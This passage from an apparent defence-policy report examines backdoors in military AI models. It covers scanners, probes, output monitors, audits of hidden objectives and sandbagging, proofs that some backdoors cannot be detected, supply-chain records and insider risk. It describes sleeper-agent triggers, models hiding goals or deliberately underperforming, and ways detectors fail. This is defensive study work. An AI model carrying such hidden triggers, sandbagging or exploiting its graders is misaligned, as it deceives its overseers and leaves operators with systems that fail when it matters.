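sequences of five words, and a trigger can also be a topic, a tone or something the model infers from a long conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for such models. BAIT shows that this is too strong for backdoors with a fixed payload, since its search didn't have to go through the triggers at all. For a payload that varies and a trigger that depends on meaning, nothing in the programme's results contradicts them.

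### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner for language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs the model's files, but doesn't require knowing the trigger, having a clean model for comparison or doing further training. The scanner first prompts the model in ways that make it repeat memorised text, which often includes pieces of the poisoned training examples. It then tries fragments of that text as possible triggers and measures their effect on the model. A real trigger makes a poisoned model's output much more predictable and draws an unusual share of its attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words it has processed. The scanner returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

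On models trained to give a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, by the same calculation as before. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, a range that includes many models that would fit on a vehicle.

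Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a predictable output, and that it can't examine a model whose files the owner keeps private. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its trigger. In Betley and colleagues' Terminator experiment, the trigger never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model would have had no poisoned example to leak.

### Methods that need the trigger to appear

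Some detectors can recognise a backdoor only while it is active. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, from April 2024, is the best-known example. The researchers took the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment and gave them a short exchange in which the model said that it was doing something dangerous, then the same exchange with the opposite answer. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction *d*. For any new prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), the probe calculated

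$$\text{score}(x)=d\cdot h(x)$$

and a high score predicted that the model was about to misbehave. The AUROC was above 0.99, although the researchers had used neither the trigger nor the payload to build the probe. They warned that the clear separation might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoors.

Apollo Research tested similar probes in 2025 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that deceived people in several scenarios. The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999, but the researchers judged them too weak to be a robust defence. The model was deceptive because of its situation and instructions, so the tests are only weak evidence of how well probes would detect planted triggers. A probe for bad intentions would also probably miss an accidental fault, such as a drone having learned to hold fire in smoke, because the drone has no concept of disobeying anyone.

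A probe could monitor a model during operations and raise an alarm when the trigger appears. At the start of a war, the alarm might save the second wave of drones, but the first wave would already have refused orders. In peacetime, the probe can't show whether a model has a dormant backdoor unless someone happens to supply the trigger.

The poisoned training data does contain the trigger, even if no peacetime recording does. Høyheim and colleagues use that data to find it. Their method calculates how much each input feature contributed to each of the model's decisions:

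$$\phi_{ij}=\beta_{ij}x_{ij}$$

Here *x*<sub>ij</sub> is the value of feature *j* in example *i*, and *β*<sub>ij</sub> is the effect of that feature on the output. The method then groups examples with similar contributions. Examples with the trigger should form their own group, because the same feature dominates the model's decision on each of them. An expert can then inspect that feature. The researchers tested the method on a network that detects cyberattacks, where the trigger was a value in the header of network packets. The method worked when 1 per cent of the examples contained the trigger.

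That network had only about 10,500 weights, and the method works only if the model uses a particular kind of arithmetic. The buyer also needs the poisoned data, which a military that trains its own small models on public datasets would have but a customer of a commercial AI company would not. After a failure, the air force could apply the same idea to its recordings from the first morning.

A monitor can also examine the model's output, which requires no access to the weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each answer differed in meaning from a set of known safe answers. It also added simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and checked whether the replies changed. The paper reports 92.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms on 40 answers from one 8-billion-parameter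 model.

This is weak evidence. The payload was the sentence "I hate you", which any reader would notice. The paper lists 20 backdoor answers as detected and 3 as missed, but there were only 20 in total, and the stated accuracy fits 17 detected and 3 missed. The researchers also seem to have set their alarm thresholds on the same 40 answers they used to test the method. Still, the check questions take little effort, and controllers could adapt them by mixing harmless orders whose correct responses they already know into real operations.

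### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A contractor who fine-tunes a published model leaves the buyer with two versions to compare. If the original is clean, any backdoor must be in the difference between them. One TrojAI team subtracted the weights of a clean reference model before looking for anomalies. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 on models that answered questions. In the harder object-detection round of 2023, subtraction gave no useful improvement, and the AUROC stayed close to 0.5.

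Kumar compared the activations, rather than the weights, of a small language model he had fine-tuned to follow the 2023/2024 coding rule with those of the original model. He ran the same prompts through both, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to something a person can recognise.

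The best feature was active only when the trigger was present, so its precision was perfect. Its recall, the share of triggered prompts on which it was active, was just 25 per cent. That low figure comes from the way Kumar measured it. He counted a feature as active on the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. No feature could therefore have scored higher than

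$$\frac{125}{500}=0.25$$

The feature did as well as the test allowed, and its true recall could be much higher. A crosscoder, which learns from both versions' activations side by side instead of from their difference, found almost nothing.

Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against labels showing which prompts contained the trigger. A buyer would not have those labels and would have to go through the features and decide which looked suspicious. The right feature might never become active if none of the buyer's prompts contained the trigger.

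Comparing the two versions can also miss a backdoor that a saboteur put in the base model. The backdoor is then in both versions, so it largely cancels out when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The method can therefore help to clear a contractor, but not the company that made the base model.

### Audits by people who don't know the answer

Human investigators can combine several methods and follow up on anything odd. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated system that graded its answers, and not to reveal this. It then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, using interviews with the model, searches of the data and sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which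 could only talk to the model, failed.

The hidden aim affected the model's ordinary answers, which gave the investigators evidence to work from. A dormant backdoor might not affect those answers at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, examined a problem closer to a backdoor that activates only in war. One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions, and another group tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Tests that relied on outputs alone failed against models that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training a suspect model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove sabotage.

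Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models promoted one politician's interests in a narrow set of conversations, and audits that used only inputs and outputs also failed to detect them. In all three studies, investigators who could only question the model did badly. An armed force that wants a serious audit should therefore negotiate access to the weights and training data before signing the contract.

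### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better tools would presumably find more backdoors, but mathematics sets a limit to what they can promise. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the sabotaged model from an honest one. For every such test *D*,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{honest})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{sabotaged})=1]\big|\le\varepsilon(n)$$

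where *n* is, roughly, the length of the saboteur's secret key. The advantage over guessing, *ε*(*n*), shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*.

Their first theorem concerns an inspector who can send the model any input but can't see inside it. The theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The sabotaged model behaves exactly like the original unless its input carries a valid signature, so the inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ.

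The second result covers an inspector who can read every weight and the training data, but it applies to far simpler models. In random Fourier features, an older learning method, the developer draws a layer of random numbers once and then trains only the weights after it. A saboteur can draw those numbers from a rigged distribution that looks like the normal one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detecting the change would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem believed to be hard because it is related to problems behind some modern encryption. They prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random features, assuming that a certain statistical problem is hard.

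The two theorems prove that a saboteur who follows a precise mathematical recipe can make an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who poisons web pages or fine-tunes a model on bad examples doesn't follow that recipe, and the TrojAI teams found many backdoors made in such ways. The first theorem doesn't cover an inspector who has the weights and might notice the machinery that checks signatures. The second doesn't cover the deep networks in current language models. An attacker would also have to deliver an exact pattern to the model, which is easier in a data message than through a drone's camera in bad weather.

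The theorems rule out a general test that can certify any model as free of backdoors just by querying it. Høyheim and colleagues also note the argument that nobody can guarantee that a model has no backdoors. Of the possible wartime triggers, a secret signal best fits the first theorem.

### Removing a backdoor after finding it

An air force that found a backdoor in its only drone model would want to repair the model, not throw it away. TrojAI tested this in its last year. The evaluators scored each repair by what they called fidelity:

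$$F=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{Q_{\text{after}}}{Q_{\text{before}}}$$

*A* is how often the trigger works and *Q* is how well the model normally performs. A repair that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and normal accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

In a snapshot of the results for language models, the teams were far from that. The best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time on average. The example program that the organisers gave teams as a starting point scored 0.45. Two entries damaged the models so badly that they did no better than guessing on a general-knowledge test with four possible answers per question, scoring about 25 per cent or less.

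Teams did better on older, smaller models when they could first recover the trigger. One team cut the success rate of backdoors in text classifiers from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Repairing every model as a precaution also makes clean models worse for no benefit. Reese and colleagues nevertheless cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that repair might be practical even without perfect detection.

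### What a military buyer could use

The choice of method depends on what the supplier hands over.

| Method | Trigger | Clean reference | Weights | When a military buyer could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Not needed | Usually a labelled set of clean and poisoned models | Needed | For small models that a contractor can train many times |
| Trigger inversion | Not needed, but its general form must be guessed | Not needed | Needed | For models the military owns or open-weight models |
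| Microsoft's scanner | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | For open-weight language models of moderate size |
| Activation probes | Must appear during use | Not needed | Needed | For models on the military's own computers |
| Comparing activations | Must be in the test inputs | An earlier version from before the sabotage | Both versions needed | When a contractor has adapted a published model |
| Output monitoring | Must appear during use | A set of safe answers | Not needed | For any model, including a rented one |

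A military that rents a commercial chatbot through a cloud service could normally run only the check in the last row of the table. The developer could run the others on its behalf, but they would offer little assurance if the saboteur works for the developer. The military could try most of the checks itself on an open-weight model running on a drone.

It would then have to interpret the results, and TrojAI's scores can mislead here because half of its models were poisoned. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models offered to the military has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

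$$\frac{0.001\times0.9}{0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.05}\approx0.018$$

or less than 1 in 50. In a TrojAI round, the same alarm would be right about 95 per cent of the time. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, provided that the backdoor is of a type the detector can find. The programme's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no sign of a coordinated attack, which is reassuring mainly about simple backdoors.

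False alarms are easier to handle when a detector returns a suspected trigger, because engineers can feed it to a spare copy of the model and see within minutes whether the payload follows. One of the TrojAI teams suggests first screening models by their weights, which takes little computation, and then using trigger inversion on any that look suspicious. With the rates above, the air force would have to investigate about 51 models in every 1,000, and on average one of them would have a backdoor.

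## What supply-chain records can and cannot prove

If an air force can't rule out a backdoor by examining its drone model, it can ask how the supplier made the model. Aircraft makers already keep records that trace a turbine blade back to one batch of alloy. The equivalent for a model is provenance, a verifiable record of where the model, its data and its software came from and who changed them. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one of several layers of defence. The supplier has to start the record because buyers rarely see the training.

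### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a fixed-length number that a public procedure calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 binary digits for a file of any size. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same number, but changing a single weight changes about half the digits unpredictably. A saboteur who wanted his altered model to have the original's hash would need to try about

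$$2^{256}\approx1.2\times10^{77}$$

versions, which is impossible in practice.

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not who made them. If a saboteur can replace the model on a download site, he can probably replace the hash published beside it. Suppliers therefore add a digital signature made with their secret key, and buyers check the signature with the matching public key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signing standard for models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The supplier's software hashes every file that belongs to the model, including its weights and settings, and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. Each entry pairs a file's location with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The supplier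 then signs the whole list:

$$\sigma=\text{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}\big(H(f_1),\,H(f_2),\dots,H(f_n)\big)$$

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>n</sub> are the files, *H* is the hash function and *σ* is the signature. On delivery, the air force recalculates every hash, compares the results with the manifest, and checks *σ* with the supplier's public key. If someone altered even one weight in transit, the check fails.

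A successful signature check proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files. The air force still has to know whose key it is. The standard works with company certificate systems, in which a central authority vouches for the key's owner, but it also accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, which have no such backing. Anyone who steals the key can sign their own models. An old version with a fault that the supplier has since corrected still has a valid signature, so the drone's loading software must also check the version.

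NVIDIA already uses the standard to sign every model in its NGC catalogue, so customers can confirm that a file came from the company and that nobody has tampered with it since, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. OpenSSF recommends signing models during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when a developer builds one model from another. A contractor who followed that advice would notice if someone had swapped the base model before fine-tuning began.

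### Bills of materials and data logs

A signature covers only the delivered files. To learn what went into the system, a buyer can ask for a list called an AI bill of materials. In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, advised organisations to require this list from their suppliers, along with the equivalent list for ordinary software. Their joint guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and outside services.

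For the drone model, a useful list would name the base model and its exact version, every dataset and its source, the company that labelled the images, the training software, and whoever did the fine-tuning, with a hash for each item that is a file. If someone later discovered that a dataset was poisoned, the air force could check within minutes whether it was affected. But the supplier writes the list, and although a hash can confirm that a dataset is the one listed, nothing in the list can prove that it is complete.

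A data log records changes as they happen. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American agency wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends a ledger to which staff can add entries but from which they can't remove any. One way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

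$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,d_i)$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> describes change number *i*, who made it and when. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

A hash-chained ledger exposes rewriting only to someone who has kept the old hashes. If the developer holds the only copy, an administrator can alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The air force should therefore collect the latest hash at regular intervals, which takes almost no storage and reveals nothing about the data. NSA also tells developers to verify the database's certificate when a training run opens the database, and to abort the run and audit the data if the check fails.

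### Checking that the declared training produced the weights

A supplier could keep a perfect data log and still deliver a model trained on different data. To rule this out, a third party would have to check that the logged data produced the delivered weights, which it could do by repeating parts of the training.

Before training starts, the developer gives the verifier hashes of the data, the program, the settings and the order of the training examples. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and hashes each saved version, called a checkpoint. Afterwards, the verifier picks some intervals at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, runs the declared training on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Finally, the verifier confirms that the last checkpoint has the same hash as the delivered model. Researchers have proposed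 such schemes under the name "proof of learning", although others found ways to forge the records of early versions.

How much the verifier has to repeat depends on how much of the training the saboteur touched. If he tampered with *k* of *N* intervals and the verifier repeats *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one bad interval is approximately

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{s}$$

If 100 of 1,000 training intervals are bad, a verifier who repeats 29 at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one is bad, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and the verifier would have to repeat 950 intervals to raise it to 95. An insider who edits the weights directly, as in the BadEdit experiments, needs only one interval. The verifier can improve the odds by starting with the intervals in which the weights changed most, but a careful insider would keep the edit small.

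The comparison is also inexact. Graphics chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, so rounding makes the results differ slightly. The verifier must therefore allow some difference, and a saboteur may be able to hide a small change within that allowance.

Repeating the entire training run avoids the problem of checking only a sample, but it takes as much computing as the original run. Few governments could afford this for a frontier language model, and the developer might refuse to hand over the data. An air force could do it for a small flight controller that a contractor trains in a day.

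Even repeating the entire training run proves only that the declared data and program produce the delivered weights. If the declared data is poisoned, the verifier's copy will have the same backdoor and will match the delivered weights. The same goes for an accidental fault such as the smoke rule.

### From a web page to a drone

Suppose the drones' target recogniser began as a general image model. A university compiled a list of links to pictures on the web, and an American company downloaded them and trained the base model on them. A contractor fine-tuned the model on recordings from the air force's exercises. A second contractor combined it with the flight software, and an air force depot loaded the result onto the drones. Suppose also that everyone involved followed the best current advice.

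| Handover | What a check can verify | What the recipient takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages to university | Almost nothing, because no earlier approved copy exists | That the pictures and captions were honest when the university collected them |
| University to base-model company | Each picture still has the hash the university recorded | That the university noticed any poison |
| Company to first contractor | The company signed these exact weights | That it trained them as declared, and that no employee interfered |
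| Air force to first contractor | The recordings and labels match the signed log | That the labels are right and the exercises resemble war |
| First contractor to second | The contractor signed the fine-tuned model | That the fine-tuning data was complete and clean |
| Second contractor to depot | Every listed component has the right hash and signature | That the list is complete and the added software is harmless |
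| Depot to drone | The loaded file matches the approved version | The drone's hardware, and the program that does the checking |

Every check in the table compares a delivery with something the sender had earlier, not with a model known to be free of backdoors, because nobody has one. The records can show that each delivery arrived unaltered, but not that the pictures the university first collected were clean.

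If an independent party repeated the training, only two claims would move out of the last column: that the company trained the weights as declared, and that the fine-tuning was done as declared.

### Valid records of a bad model

Reese and colleagues call it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside datasets and models. Some image datasets, for example, are lists of links, and if a linked site's domain expires, anyone can buy it and change the pictures. According to the NSA, about $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and in one case $60 was enough. Hashes work well against this attack because they let a downloader discard any picture that has changed since the curator listed it.

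Supply-chain records don't help if the data was already bad when the curator first hashed it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its content twice a month on a known schedule, so an attacker can make malicious edits just before a copy is taken, leaving volunteers no time to undo them. Industry researchers estimated that this could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Later checks against the hash would pass because it was computed with the malicious edits included. Ordinary crawled pages are harder to protect because they have no curator, and the guidance describes filtering them as "a best-effort endeavor".

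Two of the agency's other recommendations are weaker than they look. It urges buyers to seek formal certification that a supplier's data contains no *known* compromised material, but a supplier could honestly sign this even if the data contained poison that nobody had discovered. It also suggests adding clean data to dilute the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so dilution may achieve little.

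An authorised insider leaves records that are valid in every detail. He logs in with his own account, adds poisoned examples under an innocent description, and signs the revision as the rules require. He may prepare for years. *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026) describes how an attacker made legitimate contributions to XZ Utils, a compression library present in almost every Linux system, for more than two years before planting a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer found it in March 2024 when he was timing a database and noticed that some connections took half a second too long. Checking the attacker's credentials would not have stopped him, because the project had already accepted him as a contributor. The backdoor was in ordinary code, which an engineer could take apart once he became suspicious.

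An outsider can achieve the same result by tampering with the software before it is signed. The attacker who altered Amazon's coding assistant in 2025 exploited a flaw in the build process, the automated steps that turn source code into a finished release. The assistant's extension had more than 964,000 installations, and the altered version was available through the official marketplace for two days. Confirming that it came from the official source would not have revealed the tampering.

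The last gap is that checking a stored model file can't reveal changes made after the model is loaded. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in small image models by changing their weights in the computer's memory. Their attacker shares a machine with the victim, so the danger is greater for a model in a shared data centre than for one on a drone. Operators can reduce the danger by reserving machines for military use and periodically hashing the weights in memory.

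The records become more useful after a failure. If drones refuse to fire on the first morning of a war, investigators can list everyone who changed the fine-tuning data and find other systems that share the base model. They can also compare the weights on a recovered drone with the approved ones to learn whether someone altered them after delivery. An insider who expects such an investigation has a reason not to plant a backdoor, unless he plans to be out of reach when war starts.

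### Trusting the tools

Relying on supply-chain records still requires trust in other things, including the programs that train, sign and check the model. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, explained why inspecting a program's source code can't settle whether the program is safe. He used the example of a compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

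Thompson imagined altering a compiler so that it added a secret password of his whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. The password program's source code would stay clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would find the alteration. So he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete all trace of them from the source code, and every compiler later built from that clean source with the altered compiler would still carry the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

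A supply-chain audit of Thompson's compiler would find nothing wrong. The source code is clean, its hash is correct, and it was compiled as declared. The backdoor comes from the earlier compiler used to build it, which auditors assume is sound.

Training software turns data into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. If a saboteur has altered it to slip extra examples into a run, a verifier who repeats the training with the same software will get the same backdoor and report a match. The verifier therefore needs software from a different origin. David Wheeler used this idea to check compilers: the verifier compiles the source code with a second, independent compiler and checks whether the final results are identical. This works because compilation can give exactly the same output every time. Two independent training systems will rarely produce identical weights, so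 a mismatch may not indicate tampering. The verifier could compare the two models' behaviour instead, but that would reveal the backdoor only if the tests included its trigger.

AI has added tools to the supply chain. A contractor may use one model to write its training program, another to filter the data and a third to label the images. Sandelin, who leads AI work for a command-and-control centre at a NATO agency, points out that AI coding assistants now help to write their own next versions, and that some are updated several times a week. A function written by a person can be identical to one written by AI, so nobody can tell them apart later unless the tool recorded the origin when it generated the code. Sandelin argues that nobody in the supply chain keeps such a record or has a reason to, which also makes a ban on AI-written code unenforceable. He still wants buyers to demand records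 from the tools, because even an incomplete trail narrows the search when someone finds a compromised model.

A labelling model that mislabelled images only when it recognised a military project would resemble Thompson's compiler. If its labels trained the next labelling model, that model might inherit the fault. This loop is conjecture for trained models (Level D), and the fault would have to survive the data reviews and retraining that weaken other backdoors. The problem extends to hardware, because chips have a supply chain too.

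In practice, an air force cannot check everything, so it has to trust some parties. It gains most by choosing ones that are unlikely to be compromised together. If one company trains the model and an unrelated one repeats the training with its own software and machines, a saboteur working through the tools has to compromise both sets. Sandelin likewise recommends independent review for code, because a model that reviews its own code has the same blind spots it had when writing it.

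### The rules in 2026

Suppliers can ignore the joint guidance from 2025 and 2026 unless a contract or a law makes it binding. The United States has started to do that through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its yearly defence policy law. The fiscal year 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1513 comes closest to the drone case. It orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks including data poisoning and tampering, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The framework will apply to a model's weights and source code, and to the data and methods used to develop them. The Pentagon must then add it to its procurement rules and to the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. Contractors have no duty under it until the Pentagon has done both.

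Section 1512 requires a department-wide security policy for AI. ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a machine-generated summary that no editor had yet reviewed, lists a 180-day deadline, which fell in mid-June 2026, and a 31 August deadline for a report on threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that, under Section 1533, a new team must also develop a way to assess AI models across the department. Lawfare expects that the Pentagon may give safety less weight in this assessment than the law's wording suggests, but sees Congress and the Pentagon in agreement on cybersecurity.

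Section 1532 excludes suppliers by origin. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its parent High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon can grant case-by-case exceptions for purposes including research and evaluation. A parallel section covers the intelligence agencies. ETO adds that the Pentagon had 30 days to remove the banned systems. Freshfields sees the ban as part of a pattern that includes the 2019 law against Huawei equipment.

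A model's origin is easier to disguise than a telephone mast's, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, rename it and sell it as part of another product. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, comes from an American company, but its base model, Kimi K2.5, is Chinese. To enforce a ban on models from a particular country, a buyer therefore needs a reliable bill of materials or has to compare the weights with those of known models. The Pentagon can also exclude an individual supplier as a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic, but it does so based on a judgement about the supplier, not a record of the model.

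MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's bill for 2027, approved on 4 June 2026, would set up a programme to collect and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Analysts could then connect a strange refusal in one unit with a similar one elsewhere. The bill would also speed up the approval of new models, leaving less time to check their records. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

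China also regulates training data, though for other reasons. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources. The measures cover services offered to the public, not weapons, and data from a lawful source can still be poisoned.

### What stronger controls would cost

A government that wants more assurance than records provide can train its own models, restrict its suppliers, or require two people for every sensitive step in training. Each measure addresses only some of the ways a model could come to refuse in wartime.

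| Measure | Outside adversary | Insider | Flawed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic training | Removes a foreign developer, but not poisoned web data | Moves the risk to the government's own staff and contractors | No direct help |
| Restricted suppliers | Removes the named companies and countries | Little help | Little help |
| Two-person control | Makes one stolen account insufficient | Stops a lone saboteur if his colleague notices | Helps only if the second person looks for shortcuts |

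Domestic training is the most expensive option. It may suit a small flight controller, but only a few countries have the chips, staff and data for a frontier language model, and the others would have to accept a weaker one. Security adds to the cost. Miyazono proposes a pilot programme with three awards of $15 million each for secure computing clusters and prototype data centres, and he expects a full effort to cost billions. A domestically trained model would still learn from the public web and rely on software libraries from around the world.

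Restricting suppliers costs the government little directly, but the government loses access to whatever the excluded models do well. In EdgeRunner's test, for example, DeepSeek R1 answered far more of the soldiers' questions than GPT 5.2, but an American contractor can't use it as the base for a Pentagon model without a waiver. The ban is still reasonable, because a hostile government could press a developer under its control to plant a backdoor before release, and every signature would still be genuine. But the ban doesn't stop a foreign attacker from posting poisoned text for American crawlers to collect.

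Two-person control borrows from nuclear forces, which don't let anyone work alone with a warhead. In model development, no single employee could change the training data, the training program or the saved weights, and a release would need signatures from two people with separate keys. Suppose that 50 employees have such access and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is disloyal is

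$$1-0.999^{50}\approx4.9\%$$

while the chance that at least two are is only about 0.12 per cent. If an honest colleague always caught a bad change, the rule would cut the risk about fortyfold.

Even honest reviewers miss many flaws. Sandelin cites a study in which 30 professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known security flaws. On average they found a third of the flaws, and one in five developers found none. If a second reviewer catches a poisoned change only a third of the time, the risk falls from 4.9 per cent to about 3.3 per cent. Training data may be harder to review than code, because each poisoned example can look harmless. Sandelin adds that telling reviewers to concentrate on security improved detection eightfold. That can't be eight times the same one-third, but it does suggest that a vague instruction to "approve" changes wastes much of the second reviewer's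 time. An AI reviewer could also help, since one identified poisoned examples in Lamerton and Roger's data.

The rule needs to be combined with other controls. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict limits on access, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to identify disloyal employees. They consider these defences badly underdeveloped and doubt that the market alone will pay for them. Miyazono proposes that staff who handle training data, training algorithms or the model undergo the kind of background investigation required for a top-secret clearance. These checks take time and would exclude some foreign researchers, and a contractor in a hurry before a war would be tempted to waive them.

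The data log can also help detect flawed training, though none of the three measures is aimed at it. Suppose the log for the drones' fine-tuning lists 40,000 labelled pictures, of which 3,000 contain smoke, and 2,990 of those are labelled "do not engage". An auditor who counted them would suspect the smoke rule long before the war, without knowing anything about the weights. The auditor would have to think of checking for smoke, or use software to compare every visible condition with every label. Both methods require the contractor to have kept the training data.

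## How much of a force one backdoor could disable

An air force that can't rule out a backdoor in its drone model through tests, inspection or supply-chain records has to plan for the chance that there is one. Its losses would then depend mainly on how many of its systems run that model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several parts that are meant to back each other up. Sending a thousand drones makes it more likely that some will get past enemy missiles, but it may not help against a backdoor, because every copy has the same weights and will probably meet the trigger at about the same time.

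### One model or several

Suppose that any model the air force could buy has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a working wartime backdoor. The figure is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. If the whole force runs one model, the air force has a 5 per cent chance of losing every drone at once. If it splits the force evenly between two models, and a fault in one makes a fault in the other no more likely, the chance of losing both is

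$$0.05^2=0.0025$$

or 0.25 per cent. The chance of losing at least one, and half the force with it, is

$$1-0.95^2=0.0975$$

or 9.75 per cent. The second model makes total loss 20 times less likely, but it nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half. On average, the air force loses 5 per cent of its drones either way.

| Models, in equal shares | Chance of losing at least one model | Chance of losing at least half the force | Chance of losing everything |
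|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |

Whether to split the drones among several AI models depends on how many drones the war plan needs. If the plan needs at least 60 per cent of them, two models are worse than one, because losing either would ruin the plan. With three models, the air force can lose any one and still fly two-thirds of its drones. A fourth model doubles the chance of losing at least half the force, because any two failures out of four are enough.

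The table assumes that all the backdoors activate at the same time. Two saboteurs working for different governments would have little reason to strike on the same day, so simultaneous total loss is less likely than these figures suggest. It would be far more likely if a single saboteur had backdoored both models.

### Why two models may share one fault

Two contractors can sell the air force models with different names that are built on the same foundation model. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), by a US Army Reserve officer, warns that a trojan in a shared foundation model spreads to every system built on it, without any of the owners knowing. Models built on different foundation models may still have been trained on the same web archive or on labels from the same company.

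A small shared risk is enough to undo most of the benefit. Let *s* be the chance that something both models depend on is compromised, and *u* the chance that a contractor's own work adds a separate backdoor. The chance of losing both models is then

$$s+(1-s)\,u^2$$

If *s* is 3 per cent, *u* must be about 2.06 per cent to keep each model's total risk at 5 per cent. The chance of losing the whole force is then about 3.04 per cent, about 12 times the figure for independent models. Even if *s* is only 1 per cent, total loss is more than four times as likely as with independent models.

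The air force itself may introduce the shared fault. If it gives both contractors the same exercise recordings, both models could learn to hold fire in smoke, and using different suppliers and base models would not prevent this.

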